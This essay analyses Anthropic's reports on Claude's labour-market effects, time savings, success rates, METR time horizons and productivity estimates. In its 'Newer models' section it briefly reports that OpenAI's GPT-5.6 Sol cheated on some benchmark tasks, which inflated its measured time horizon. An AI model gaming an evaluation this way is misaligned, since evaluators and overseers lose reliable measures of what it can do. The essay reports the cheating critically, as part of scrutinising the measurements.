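Completely automating today's tasks wouldn't necessarily shrink the job to the work that remains. If Claude makes trips easier to plan, travel agents might plan more complicated trips for more customers instead of spending the day printing tickets. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on whether higher productivity at a task increases demand for it.

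The January report cites work by Gans and Goldfarb, who argue that when AI automates part of a job, the tasks it can't do become bottlenecks, and the people who do them can earn more, at least until AI can do the whole job. By this argument, travel agents' pay might rise, although the exercise predicts a fall.

There is also evidence against the prediction that employment will rise in deskilled jobs. The same report cites a 2020 study by Webb, which found that employment and wages in an occupation tend to fall after patents appear for technologies that automate its tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory cite other research in which AI reduces demand for an occupation when it affects many of its tasks, but less so when the effect is concentrated in a few, because workers can then spend more time on the others. The exercise doesn't account for how concentrated the covered tasks are.

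#### Schooling and expertise can point in opposite directions

The wage and employment predictions depend on using schooling as a measure of expertise, which Appel and colleagues themselves question. Their model gives the electrician's wiring task a low schooling score, but the task would count as expert work in Autor and Thompson's framework.

This could reverse a prediction. Suppose Claude took over an electrician's written quotes and inspection reports, and the model estimated that this paperwork requires more years of schooling than the wiring. Removing the paperwork would lower the job's average schooling, so the exercise would predict lower pay and more electricians. But the paperwork requires less expertise than the wiring, so removing it would raise the job's average expertise, and the same framework would predict higher pay and fewer electricians.

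The three main examples aren't equally vulnerable to this. For technical writers, the removed tasks are rated as needing about three to five more years of schooling than the remaining ones, and analysing a specialist field takes expertise by almost any definition. For travel agents the gap is one and a half to two years, which is small given that a model inferred the schooling from the wording of one sentence. The real estate example is plausible on either measure, since most people would agree negotiating with an architecture firm is harder than keeping records.

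Claude's high effective coverage of radiology comes from interpreting images and writing reports, the tasks for which radiologists train for years. Removing those tasks would leave the hands-on and administrative work, and that change would probably count as deskilling in the exercise. Axios and Goldman both present radiology as a profession that AI could upskill by taking over time-consuming work and leaving more time for patients. That is plausible only if AI helps radiologists read images faster while they remain responsible for the reading.

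#### Claude is least reliable on the hardest tasks

Deleting a task also assumes that Claude can do it. On Claude.ai, Claude succeeds somewhat less often at tasks with more demanding prompts, so the exercise is most likely to be wrong about the tasks that produce the deskilling result.

A gentler version would delete only the part of each task that Claude completes successfully. If Claude covered a quarter of all work and succeeded two-thirds of the time, the average schooling of the remaining work would be about 13.0 years instead of 12.8, which makes the drop about 40% smaller. This still assumes that people can tell the successes from the failures without extra work.

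In practice, someone has to check Claude's work. McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economic research, told Axios that Claude can put together an overview of research in minutes, but that its value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. A technical writer who no longer analyses developments in a field might still need to know the field just as well to notice when Claude's analysis is wrong. An exercise that deletes the whole task can't represent one that takes fewer hours but requires the same skill.

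### What workers think AI can't do

In its spring 2026 survey, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers fell between the observed exposure of their occupations and the higher feasibility ratings. People in more exposed occupations tended to give higher shares, which gives the exposure rankings some outside support.

Observed exposure may be too low because it misses work that people do with other AI products, or because of its 100-use threshold. But the survey respondents are also unusual, because they use Claude often and may not do every task that O*NET lists for their occupation. An accountant who only prepares spreadsheets could truthfully say that AI can do most of their job, even if it can do much less of accounting as a whole.

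Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, people most often named work that depends on judgement and knowing the particular situation. They also mentioned building trust and managing people, which the most experienced workers were especially likely to name.

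People have an obvious motive to believe that their own experience is hard to replace, so these answers don't prove it. But they do describe a kind of skill that the task-removal exercise can't capture. The exercise treats two real estate managers as having the same O*NET tasks and the same estimated schooling, even if one started last month and the other has spent 20 years learning which contractors to trust.

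Close to six in ten respondents also expect AI's share of their tasks to be in a higher range the following year than at present, and over a third thought AI would by then be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks. The expected increase was about the same in occupations with high and low exposure. If the respondents are right, the tasks that remain in today's exercise are a poor guide to what will remain in a few years, even in jobs where Claude has so far barely been used.

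## Does Claude save more time on more skilled work?

By Anthropic's estimates, Claude speeds up work more when the prompt takes more schooling to understand, but it also fails slightly more often. For two tasks of equal length, these effects nearly cancel out. Claude still saves more minutes per software request than per personal request, mainly because software requests would take longer without it.

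Anthropic measures time savings as a speedup, the estimated time a person would take alone divided by the estimated time they would take with Claude. Cutting a task from an hour to ten minutes is a speedup of six. On Claude.ai, the average speedup is nine for prompts that take 12 years of schooling to understand (high school) and 12 for prompts that take 16 years (a college degree). Speedups are higher on the API at every level of schooling. These figures are averages by O*NET task and include only tasks with at least 100 conversations.

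Claude completes 70% of tasks whose prompts are below high-school level, such as answering basic questions about products, and 66% of those at college level, such as developing analysis plans. The kind of request seems to matter more than the education level of the prompt. Claude succeeds at 61% of software requests and 78% of personal ones, although their prompts differ by less than five years of schooling.

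Success rates also differ by platform, at 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API. Anthropic suggests this is because people in a chat can correct Claude and try again. The API figure may also be too low, because if Claude Code takes 20 calls to fix a bug, most of those calls end with the bug still there.

### One hour of work, with and without Claude

Anthropic reports that complex tasks keep their advantage after it discounts speedups by the success rate, but whether they do depends on how one applies the discount. The table shows a calculation, not Anthropic's, for a task that would take an hour without Claude. It uses the 70% success rate for prompts below high-school level as a stand-in for the rate on high-school prompts.

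| | High-school prompt | College prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 9 | 12 |
| Time with Claude | 6.7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of time saved | 89% | 92% |
| Success rate | 70% | 66% |
| Speedup × success rate | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Share of time saved × success rate | 62% | 61% |
| Average time if a person redoes every failure | 24.7 minutes | 25.4 minutes |

Multiplying speedup by success rate gives a result about a quarter higher for college-level tasks than for high-school tasks. This is the right calculation for someone who has an endless supply of similar tasks and can discard the failures. In an hour, that person could attempt 12 college-level tasks and finish 7.9, or attempt 9 high-school tasks and finish 6.3.

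Most people have a particular task to finish, so they care how many minutes they save. When Claude succeeds, the college task takes only 1 minute and 40 seconds less than the high-school one. But Claude fails at the college task four more times in every hundred attempts, and each failure means an hour of work by hand. On average the extra failures add 2.4 minutes per task, which is more than the higher speedup saves. Counting the redone work, both speedups shrink to about 2.4x.

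The difference between 62% and 61% is too small to show that simpler work benefits more. If the success rate for high-school prompts were 68% instead of 70%, the two figures would be equal.

Real tasks vary in length. Anthropic estimates that a software request would take a professional 3.3 hours alone and a personal request 1.8 hours, while each takes about 15 minutes with Claude. If people redo every failed task themselves, Claude saves about 105 minutes per software request and 70 per personal one. That is 53% of the original time for software and 64% for personal requests. The software savings are probably somewhat overstated, because Claude fails more often on longer tasks, which also take the longest to redo.

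These comparisons also assume that the user could have done the work alone. Claude classified 18% of software requests as beyond what the user could do alone. For someone like the shop owner, the alternative was to hire a programmer or keep the broken program, so a speedup doesn't really describe the benefit.

Larger speedups don't seem to lead people to hand over more of their skilled work. Anthropic found almost no relationship between the schooling needed for a prompt and the share of use that is automated. Claude.ai users leave slightly more decisions to Claude on complex tasks, but Claude has less autonomy on the API at every level of schooling.

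### Can Claude time its own work?

Claude estimates both times and the schooling level, so the higher speedup for college-level prompts could come from errors in those estimates. If Claude overestimated the unaided time for those prompts by a third but estimated the high-school prompts correctly, the true speedup would be ninefold for both. This error is plausible because a request full of technical terms may look time-consuming even if a specialist could handle it quickly.

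Claude's time estimates correlate with the time people spent on software tasks, but the correlation would be just as strong if Claude doubled every estimate. A comparison across levels of schooling also requires Claude to be equally accurate about legal research and recipes, and a test on software can't show that. The evidence for Claude's judgements of its own success is even weaker.

Anthropic also points to white-collar workers' greater use of AI, but that could have other causes, such as better access.

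The estimated time with Claude is probably too short, because a transcript doesn't show the user testing a program or checking a report's facts afterwards. Ten minutes of checking on the hour-long task would reduce the ninefold speedup for high-school work to 3.6 and the twelvefold speedup for college work to 4. If the college task took 15 minutes to check instead, its speedup would be 3, lower than the high-school task's.

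The direction of Anthropic's result is believable, but its size is not well established. The speedup figures of nine and 12 are best read as estimates of how quickly Claude and the user produce an answer, before anyone has checked whether it is good.

### How long a task can Claude complete?

Claude's success rate falls more clearly with the length of a task than with the schooling it requires. On the API, the rate is about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. Anthropic's fitted line reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success falls much more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours if extended.

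METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a much shorter limit of about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of Anthropic's November data. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives AI agents a fixed set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear criteria for success, and records how long skilled contractors take on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR calls that length the model's time horizon.

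The horizon is measured in human working time, and the model is usually several times faster. METR's testers start with little background on the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need less.

Anthropic gives two main reasons why its figures are higher than METR's. METR assigns every task, while Claude's users choose their own and may avoid requests they expect to fail. Users can also split a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way. The 19 hours therefore describe what Claude and an attentive person can do together, not what Claude can do alone.

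Another reason may be that Claude graded its own work. Anthropic's lines are so flat that a small error in the success rate moves the crossing point a lot. On the API, the success rate drops by about three percentage points per extra hour between the shortest tasks and the 3.5-hour mark. If Claude overstated its success rate by five percentage points, the true crossing would be at about two hours, the same as METR's. On Claude.ai, the rate drops by only about one point per hour, so the same error would move the crossing from 19 hours to around 14.

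#### Newer models

METR's horizons have grown quickly since Sonnet 4.5, though the estimates have also become much less precise.

| Model | Task length at 50% success in METR's tests |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on scoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

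The Opus figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because the test had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those take people. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

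METR then added much longer tasks and published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be about 20 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, but this ratio is approximate because the set of tasks has changed and most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

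Two outside analyses suggest that the growth is real, even if the exact horizon lengths are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the calculation allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter.

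In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined whether tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Sonnet 4.5 was already past that easy range, so the range can't explain the progress since then.

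The results in Anthropic's chart may not improve as fast as METR's. If people give a better model harder work, its success rate on real requests can stay the same while its abilities grow.

#### Skilled work that is hard to check

METR's long tasks mostly have checkable answers, and models do worse on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

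One reason is that companies train the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success. This works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the result. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right. Both kinds of work take a lot of education, so years of schooling can't show which one Claude will speed up.

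Coding agents' success rates at OpenAI also vary widely between kinds of skilled work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

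The 46% is close to Anthropic's 50% success rate on 3.5-hour API tasks, even though OpenAI's agents were about a year newer. Either OpenAI's research tasks are harder than typical API requests, or Anthropic's success rates are too high, or both.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such data that METR's horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work. By Faisal's summary of the calculation, tasks that agents complete 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 to 41 times longer. Naam's figures suggest that people should expect to step in often. They describe AI research at two companies and use an 80% success rate rather than 50%, so they don't contradict the finding that models can complete some very long tasks.

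### What independent measurements show

The best test of time savings is to assign people at random to work with or without AI and time them. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as a 20% slowdown, meaning an hour's work took about 72 minutes with AI. Anthropic's estimates for software requests, by contrast, imply about a 13-fold speedup.

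The tools in that trial predate Sonnet 4.5, so the result is a poor guide to current models. It is still a reason to be cautious about estimates based on transcripts, because a transcript shows how quickly the code was written but not how long an expert then spent reading and repairing it. The developers in the trial were also experienced, while many Claude users work on things they know less well and may have more to gain.

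METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker and colleagues consider its data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who refused benefit most from it, the trial would underestimate the average speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

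A newer METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot had only one task, but it is good evidence that the choice of model matters for skilled researchers. It can't measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

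#### Faster coding and slower reviews

Time saved on one task may not make the whole job faster. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with those at firms that hadn't yet. This comparison is weaker than random assignment because firms choose when to adopt, but it covers ordinary work on a much larger scale.

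Both coding assistants and more independent AI agents raised coding productivity, but the amount of finished software rose by less. For agents, Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review, in which other programmers check a change before the firm accepts it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This extra work for reviewers offsets some of the time that AI saves the code's author.

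MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar result, in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but their output of new software didn't grow as much. DeepTech's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same study of 100,000 developers. The amount of code rose 17-fold, while the amount of software rose by only about 30%. Lines of code are a bad measure of productivity because AI can write long programs as easily as short ones.

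Together, these studies suggest that programmers gain much less than Anthropic's speedups imply, but still gain. They all cover software or AI research, so they can't show whether time savings rise with schooling across the economy. Testing that would take trials that compare, for example, lawyers with receptionists, using the same model and the same way of measuring time.

### From single tasks to the whole economy

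Anthropic also uses its speedup figures to estimate how much AI could raise US labour productivity, the value that workers produce per hour. It had earlier estimated that widespread adoption could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, which would roughly double the usual rate. After those ten years, an hour of work would produce nearly 20% more than it otherwise would.

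The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics about how an improvement in one part of the economy affects the total. The effect is the size of the improvement multiplied by that part's share of the economy. A large speedup on a task that few people are paid to do therefore adds little, and a modest one on a very common task can add more. Anthropic applies it as follows:

productivity gain = sum over tasks of (share of wages × natural logarithm of speedup)

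If a task accounts for 0.1% of US wages and Claude makes it nine times faster, the economy gains about 0.22%, which is 0.1% multiplied by 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. Anthropic adds up these gains, assumes they arrive over ten years, and includes the extra investment that firms would make as their workers became more productive. It assumes no gain for tasks without speedup data.

The logarithm makes differences between high speedups matter less. The logarithm of 12, the college-level speedup, is 2.5, so a college-level task counts for only 13% more than a high-school task with the same share of wages. Multiplying by the success rates, 66% for college-level tasks and 70% for high-school tasks, reduces that advantage to about 7%. So even under Anthropic's own method, skilled work has only a small advantage per dollar of wages.

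Discounting each task by its success rate lowers the estimated gain in annual US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 with the Claude.ai data and 1.0 with the API data. One extra point a year would still return growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s. The discount counts a failed task as saving no time, but doesn't subtract the time people spend on failed attempts or on checking successful ones.

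#### When slow tasks hold back fast ones

The 1.8-point estimate also assumes that workers can benefit fairly easily from speeding up only part of their job. Anthropic tests this by varying the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how well more of one task can make up for less of another. A teacher's lesson planning and classroom time have a low elasticity, because more of one can't replace the other. The elasticity is higher for a consultant who can respond to faster report writing by taking on more reports and holding fewer meetings.

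For each occupation, Anthropic combines the speedups of its tasks, where σ is the elasticity:

occupation speedup = (sum over tasks of time share × speedup^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This formula doesn't work directly when the elasticity is exactly 1, so Anthropic uses the logarithms from Hulten's theorem instead. Two hypothetical jobs show what changes. In the first, Claude makes half of the work nine times faster and doesn't affect the rest. In the second, it makes all of the work three times faster.

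| Elasticity | Half the work nine times faster | All the work three times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.7 | 3 |

The elasticity matters only in the first job, where Claude's help is concentrated in some of the tasks. At 0.5, the half of the work that Claude doesn't speed up limits the worker's overall gain, while at 1.5 the worker benefits more from the half that it does. API use is concentrated in fewer tasks and occupations than Claude.ai use, so the productivity estimate for API use changes more when the elasticity is raised or lowered.

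| Assumptions | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Elasticity of 1, discounted for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, discounted for failures | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The figures are percentage points of extra productivity growth per year. Anthropic gives the undiscounted results at 0.5 and 1.5 as ranges. The table assigns one end of each range to each platform, based on Anthropic's statement that the API estimate is more sensitive.

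The lower estimates seem more realistic for the near future. An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same answer as timing a worker who keeps doing the same mix of tasks. In the first invented job, the faster half of the day shrinks to a ninth of its length and the other half doesn't change, so the work takes 56% of the original time, a speedup of 1.8. The review delays that Chen and Stratton found also suggest a low elasticity between writing and checking code, since more code is of little use until someone has approved it. But firms may reorganize their work over ten years, which would make a higher elasticity more plausible.

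#### The effect of rare tasks

The choice of which tasks to count affects the estimate even more than the elasticity does, according to a footnote in Anthropic's report. The main estimate includes only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample of one million. Counting every task with at least 15 would raise the estimate from 1.8 points a year to roughly 5.

Anthropic chose the 200-conversation threshold because it reproduces the earlier 1.8-point estimate, which came from a sample of 100,000 conversations, so the match on Claude.ai is no evidence that the earlier estimate was right. The API result is slightly more informative because Anthropic didn't choose the threshold to fit that result, but it depends on the same kind of time estimates.

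The threshold has such a large effect because once a task is included, the calculation ignores how often people use Claude for it. Suppose 15 conversations matched a task that a million Americans do at work. If 15 is enough to pass the threshold, Anthropic assumes that all of those workers get the full speedup, even if most have never used Claude. Otherwise, it assumes that none of them will become faster.

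## Which users and places get the most from it?

Claude succeeds more often for people who have used it for at least six months and for people who know the subject they are asking about. Use per person is highest in rich countries and in US states with many technical workers. Experienced users and rich places differ from others in many ways, though, so it is hard to tell how much experience itself improves success or how much income itself increases use.

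### Do better prompts get better answers?

In the November 2025 data, places where the average prompt takes more schooling to read also get answers that take more schooling to read. The correlation is 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. Anthropic concludes from this that the way people prompt Claude "determines how effective it can be".

The correlation isn't enough to support that conclusion. Reading level doesn't measure quality, and a plain answer to a plain question may be what the user needed. The figures are also country averages, which can correlate almost perfectly for reasons unrelated to how people word their prompts.

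Suppose people ask only for recipes and academic papers, and rewording a request never changes the answer. Prompts for recipes take 9 years of schooling to read and their answers take 10, while prompts and answers for academic papers both take 16. A country where 80% of requests are for recipes averages 10.4 years for prompts and 11.2 for answers. A country where 20% are for recipes averages 14.6 and 14.8. Every other mix falls on the straight line through those two points, so the correlation between prompt and answer averages across countries would be exactly 1.

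Real requests differ about this much in reading level, so the mix of requests could explain much of the correlation. A better test would be to give Claude the same request in both simple and sophisticated wording and have people rate the answers.

Claude doesn't clearly succeed more often with sophisticated prompts. It succeeds less often in countries where prompts take more schooling to read, possibly because educated populations attempt harder tasks. Across US states, it succeeds more often where prompts take more schooling to read, but that link disappears once Anthropic controls for income and other features of use.

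By June 2026, answers took about one more year of schooling to read than prompts, up from no gap in November, when both averaged 12.2 years. Anthropic found the widest gaps when users described something they wanted built, such as images (2.6 years), games (1.9) and apps or websites (1.7). The gap was close to zero for blog posts, academic papers and emails, possibly because users paste in a draft written in the style they want. Some of the difference is only tone, since people type short, informal requests and Claude replies in polished prose, but it does show that simple prompts don't always get equally simple answers.

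### Do people get better with practice?

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared users who had signed up at least six months before the February sample with those who signed up later. Claude succeeded about five percentage points more often for the earlier group.

Those users are also seven percentage points more likely to use Claude for their jobs, and their prompts take 6% more schooling to understand. The kinds of request whose users are most experienced include AI research and startup fundraising, while those whose users are newest include haikus, sports scores and party food.

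To check whether the choice of task explains the gap, Anthropic compared experienced and newer users within the same O*NET task and the same narrow cluster of requests, such as financial analysis of a particular company. The gap shrank to about three points. Adding controls for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country brought it to about four. (Anthropic's summary gives the difference as 10%, which matches five points only if newer users succeed about half the time.)

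The finding comes from comparing different people in the same week, so it can't show whether any of them improved. The Decoder reported it as showing that people's results improve the longer they use Claude. That effect, usually called learning by doing, is one possible explanation.

Self-selection is one alternative explanation. A programmer who joined in 2024 may have been good at describing problems from the start, and comparing people within the same task doesn't remove that advantage. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements also brought many first-time users into the newer group.

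Another possible explanation is that dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 people join, and Claude succeeds 75% of the time for half of them and 55% for the other half, an average of 65%. Six months later, 40 people from the first half and 20 from the second still use it. If they all have the same number of conversations, the success rate is now 68%, although nobody has improved. That 3-point increase is as large as the gap within tasks.

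Separating these explanations requires following the same people over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) did this for Bing Copilot users and found that their habits changed very little. Future heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations, and changes in overall use patterns came mostly from new users. Individuals' messages became 6–10% more complex over time, but their task completion rate rose by only 0–2%.

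People may have more to learn about Claude than about Bing Copilot, because they can give Claude longer tasks. But following the same people is the better study design, and it suggests that practice accounts for a small part of the five points.

Practice may help because experienced Claude users are more likely to refine a piece of work with Claude and less likely to hand it over whole. According to Anthropic, researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, one of the outside groups given access to Claude's usage data in 2026, found that this kind of back-and-forth often improves the result, as working through misunderstandings leads people to clarify what they want.

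People may also learn which model to choose. In February, paying users chose Opus, then the most capable class of Claude models, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. If experienced users have learned to choose well, the four-point estimate leaves out that benefit, because it compares people who used the same model.

### Knowing the subject and knowing how to code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on users' skills. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them.

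The rating applies to the task, not the person. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notice when it gets a case wrong.

The study measures success in two ways. For judged success, Claude reads the transcript and decides whether the person achieved their goal fully, partly or not at all. Verified success also requires at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change to the project's code that matches the request, or the user confirming it worked. A session can go well without leaving such evidence, so a verified success rate of 30% doesn't mean the other 70% failed.

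| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

"Trouble" here means errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. A session with trouble counts as abandoned if it fails and produces no code. Anthropic adjusted the success rates by comparing sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and whether the user worked in software.

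Most of the benefit of subject knowledge comes from reaching an intermediate level, and expertise adds only a little more. Subject knowledge matters partly because of how users and Claude divide the work. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, so someone who doesn't understand the problem is weakest at deciding what to do, which Claude mostly leaves to them.

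Experts also get more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led Claude to take 12 actions, compared with five for a typical novice prompt. But much of that gap reflects the work each group chose. After controls, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over four steps.

The link between expertise and success is partly built into the measures. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. When a session goes badly for other reasons, Claude may correct a confused user, who then looks like a novice. The first problem affects only verified success, so it can't fully explain the link, which also appears with the looser measure. The second could affect both measures. METR was running its own study of Claude Code conversations in 2026, but the early results Anthropic described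 in August were about time savings, not expertise.

#### How much of an advantage do programmers have?

Anthropic could infer users' occupations in about 70% of sessions, using clues such as file names, legal documents or financial reports. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven points of the software workers' rate, and managers slightly exceeded it.

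The managers' lead may come from their experience of directing other people's work, or from being more likely to tell Claude that something worked. The programmers' five-point lead over other users could also be partly due to how success is measured, because programmers routinely save changes and run tests, which leaves the required evidence. The gap almost disappears when partial success is counted too, at 89% against 88%. But nearly everyone meets that looser standard, so real differences in quality could go undetected.

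A programmer's training seems to give only a small advantage on the coding tasks that people choose to bring to Claude. The gap between novices and intermediate users is more than twice as large as that advantage, at least 13 points. A lawyer who knows which clauses a contract needs may be better at directing Claude to write a contract-checking program than a programmer who doesn't.

This doesn't show that the lawyer could replace the programmer. The occupational figures appear to be simple averages, and programmers may attempt harder work, such as changing a payment system that thousands of people depend on. Lawyers who use a coding tool are also not typical of their profession, and people outside software occupations, such as scientists and financial analysts, may have written code for years. The transcripts don't show whether the program was safe or whether anyone kept using it.

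Success rates rose in both groups over the seven months, but the five-point gap between them stayed the same. If Claude were quickly making coding knowledge irrelevant, the gap should have narrowed.

### What users say they gain

In the spring 2026 survey, large majorities reported that AI had made them more productive.

| Reported effect | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Faster work | 86% |
| A wider range of work | 82% |
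| Better work | 69% |
| Learning more | 68% |
| More valuable skills | 57% |
| Savings on services they would otherwise buy | 27% |

The survey left out infrequent users, so these percentages describe regular users' opinions. Among everyone who has tried Claude, the share who benefited could be a lot lower.

Anthropic found that people who automate more of their sessions are more likely to think AI has made their skills more valuable, and are more optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job. This seems to conflict with the March finding that the more successful, experienced users delegate less. One possible reason is that people who already like AI are more willing to hand work over. The pattern holds after controlling for how long people have used Claude, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

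People who delegated heavily reported learning about as much as others did. That is mildly reassuring to anyone worried that delegating erodes skills, but people may not notice a skill fading if they rarely use it without help.

### Men and women use Claude differently

Compared with men in similar occupations, the women in the survey used Claude Code for a smaller share of their sessions, automated less, and were slightly less likely to use Claude for work. They spent more active time in chat and went back and forth with Claude more.

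Individuals differ much more than the average man and woman do. The gap between men and women in Claude Code's share of sessions is 6.3 percentage points, or 0.24 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 26 points. Many women therefore use Claude Code for a larger share of their sessions than the average man.

A separate survey suggests that the gap in the use of coding tools extends beyond Claude users. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. Although 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent such as Claude Code more than once a week. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use one that often as those with typically female names.

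The gap remained among researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. It was slightly larger among people who had already tried AI for research, so reluctance to try AI can't explain it. The respondents had signed up for a study that offered access to Claude, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

Thirty-nine percent of economists used coding agents, compared with only 4% of education researchers. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use them than researchers elsewhere.

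It is less clear how much non-users would gain from coding agents. Users had posted about 75% more working papers over six months than others at the same career stage in their discipline, but had not submitted more papers to journals. They may have been more productive before they adopted the tools. Anthropic is running an experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code, which should provide better evidence.

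### Which US states use Claude most?

To compare places of different sizes, Anthropic uses an index that adjusts for population:

usage index = place's share of Claude use ÷ place's share of the working-age population

An index of 1 means a place uses Claude as much as its population would predict. Denmark's index was 2.1 in November 2025, about twice the expected use. Within the US, the District of Columbia had the highest index in August 2025, at 3.82, according to Anthropic. Commuters may inflate that figure, because conversations are assigned to places by internet address. Someone who lives in Virginia but uses Claude at an office in Washington adds to the District's use but not to its population.

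States with a larger share of technical workers use Claude more per person. In the November data, a 1% higher share of workers in Computer and Mathematical occupations (4.04% instead of 4%, for example) goes with 0.36% more use per person. If the relationship holds over larger differences, a state with twice the share of technical workers would have about 28% more use per person (2 to the power of 0.36 is about 1.28).

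The 0.36 is the slope of the line through the states. It may look small, but the factor can still account for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states because that figure describes how closely they follow the line.

The slope also roughly fits the rest of the data. If technical workers do about 36% of the chatting in a typical state, then 1% more of them adds about 0.36% to the total, as long as everyone else's habits stay the same. Programming makes up about a third of Claude.ai conversations, which is close to 36%, but the two figures come from different kinds of data and the match could be partly luck.

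Anthropic found that Claude use per person was higher in states whose mix of occupations more closely matched the mix of tasks in Claude's data. Use per person tends to be higher in states with many arts and media workers and lower in those with many transport workers.

Income predicts Claude use less reliably within the US. In the August data, states with 1% more economic output per person had, on average, 1.8% more use, but income explained less than half of the variation between states.

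### How do rich and poor countries differ?

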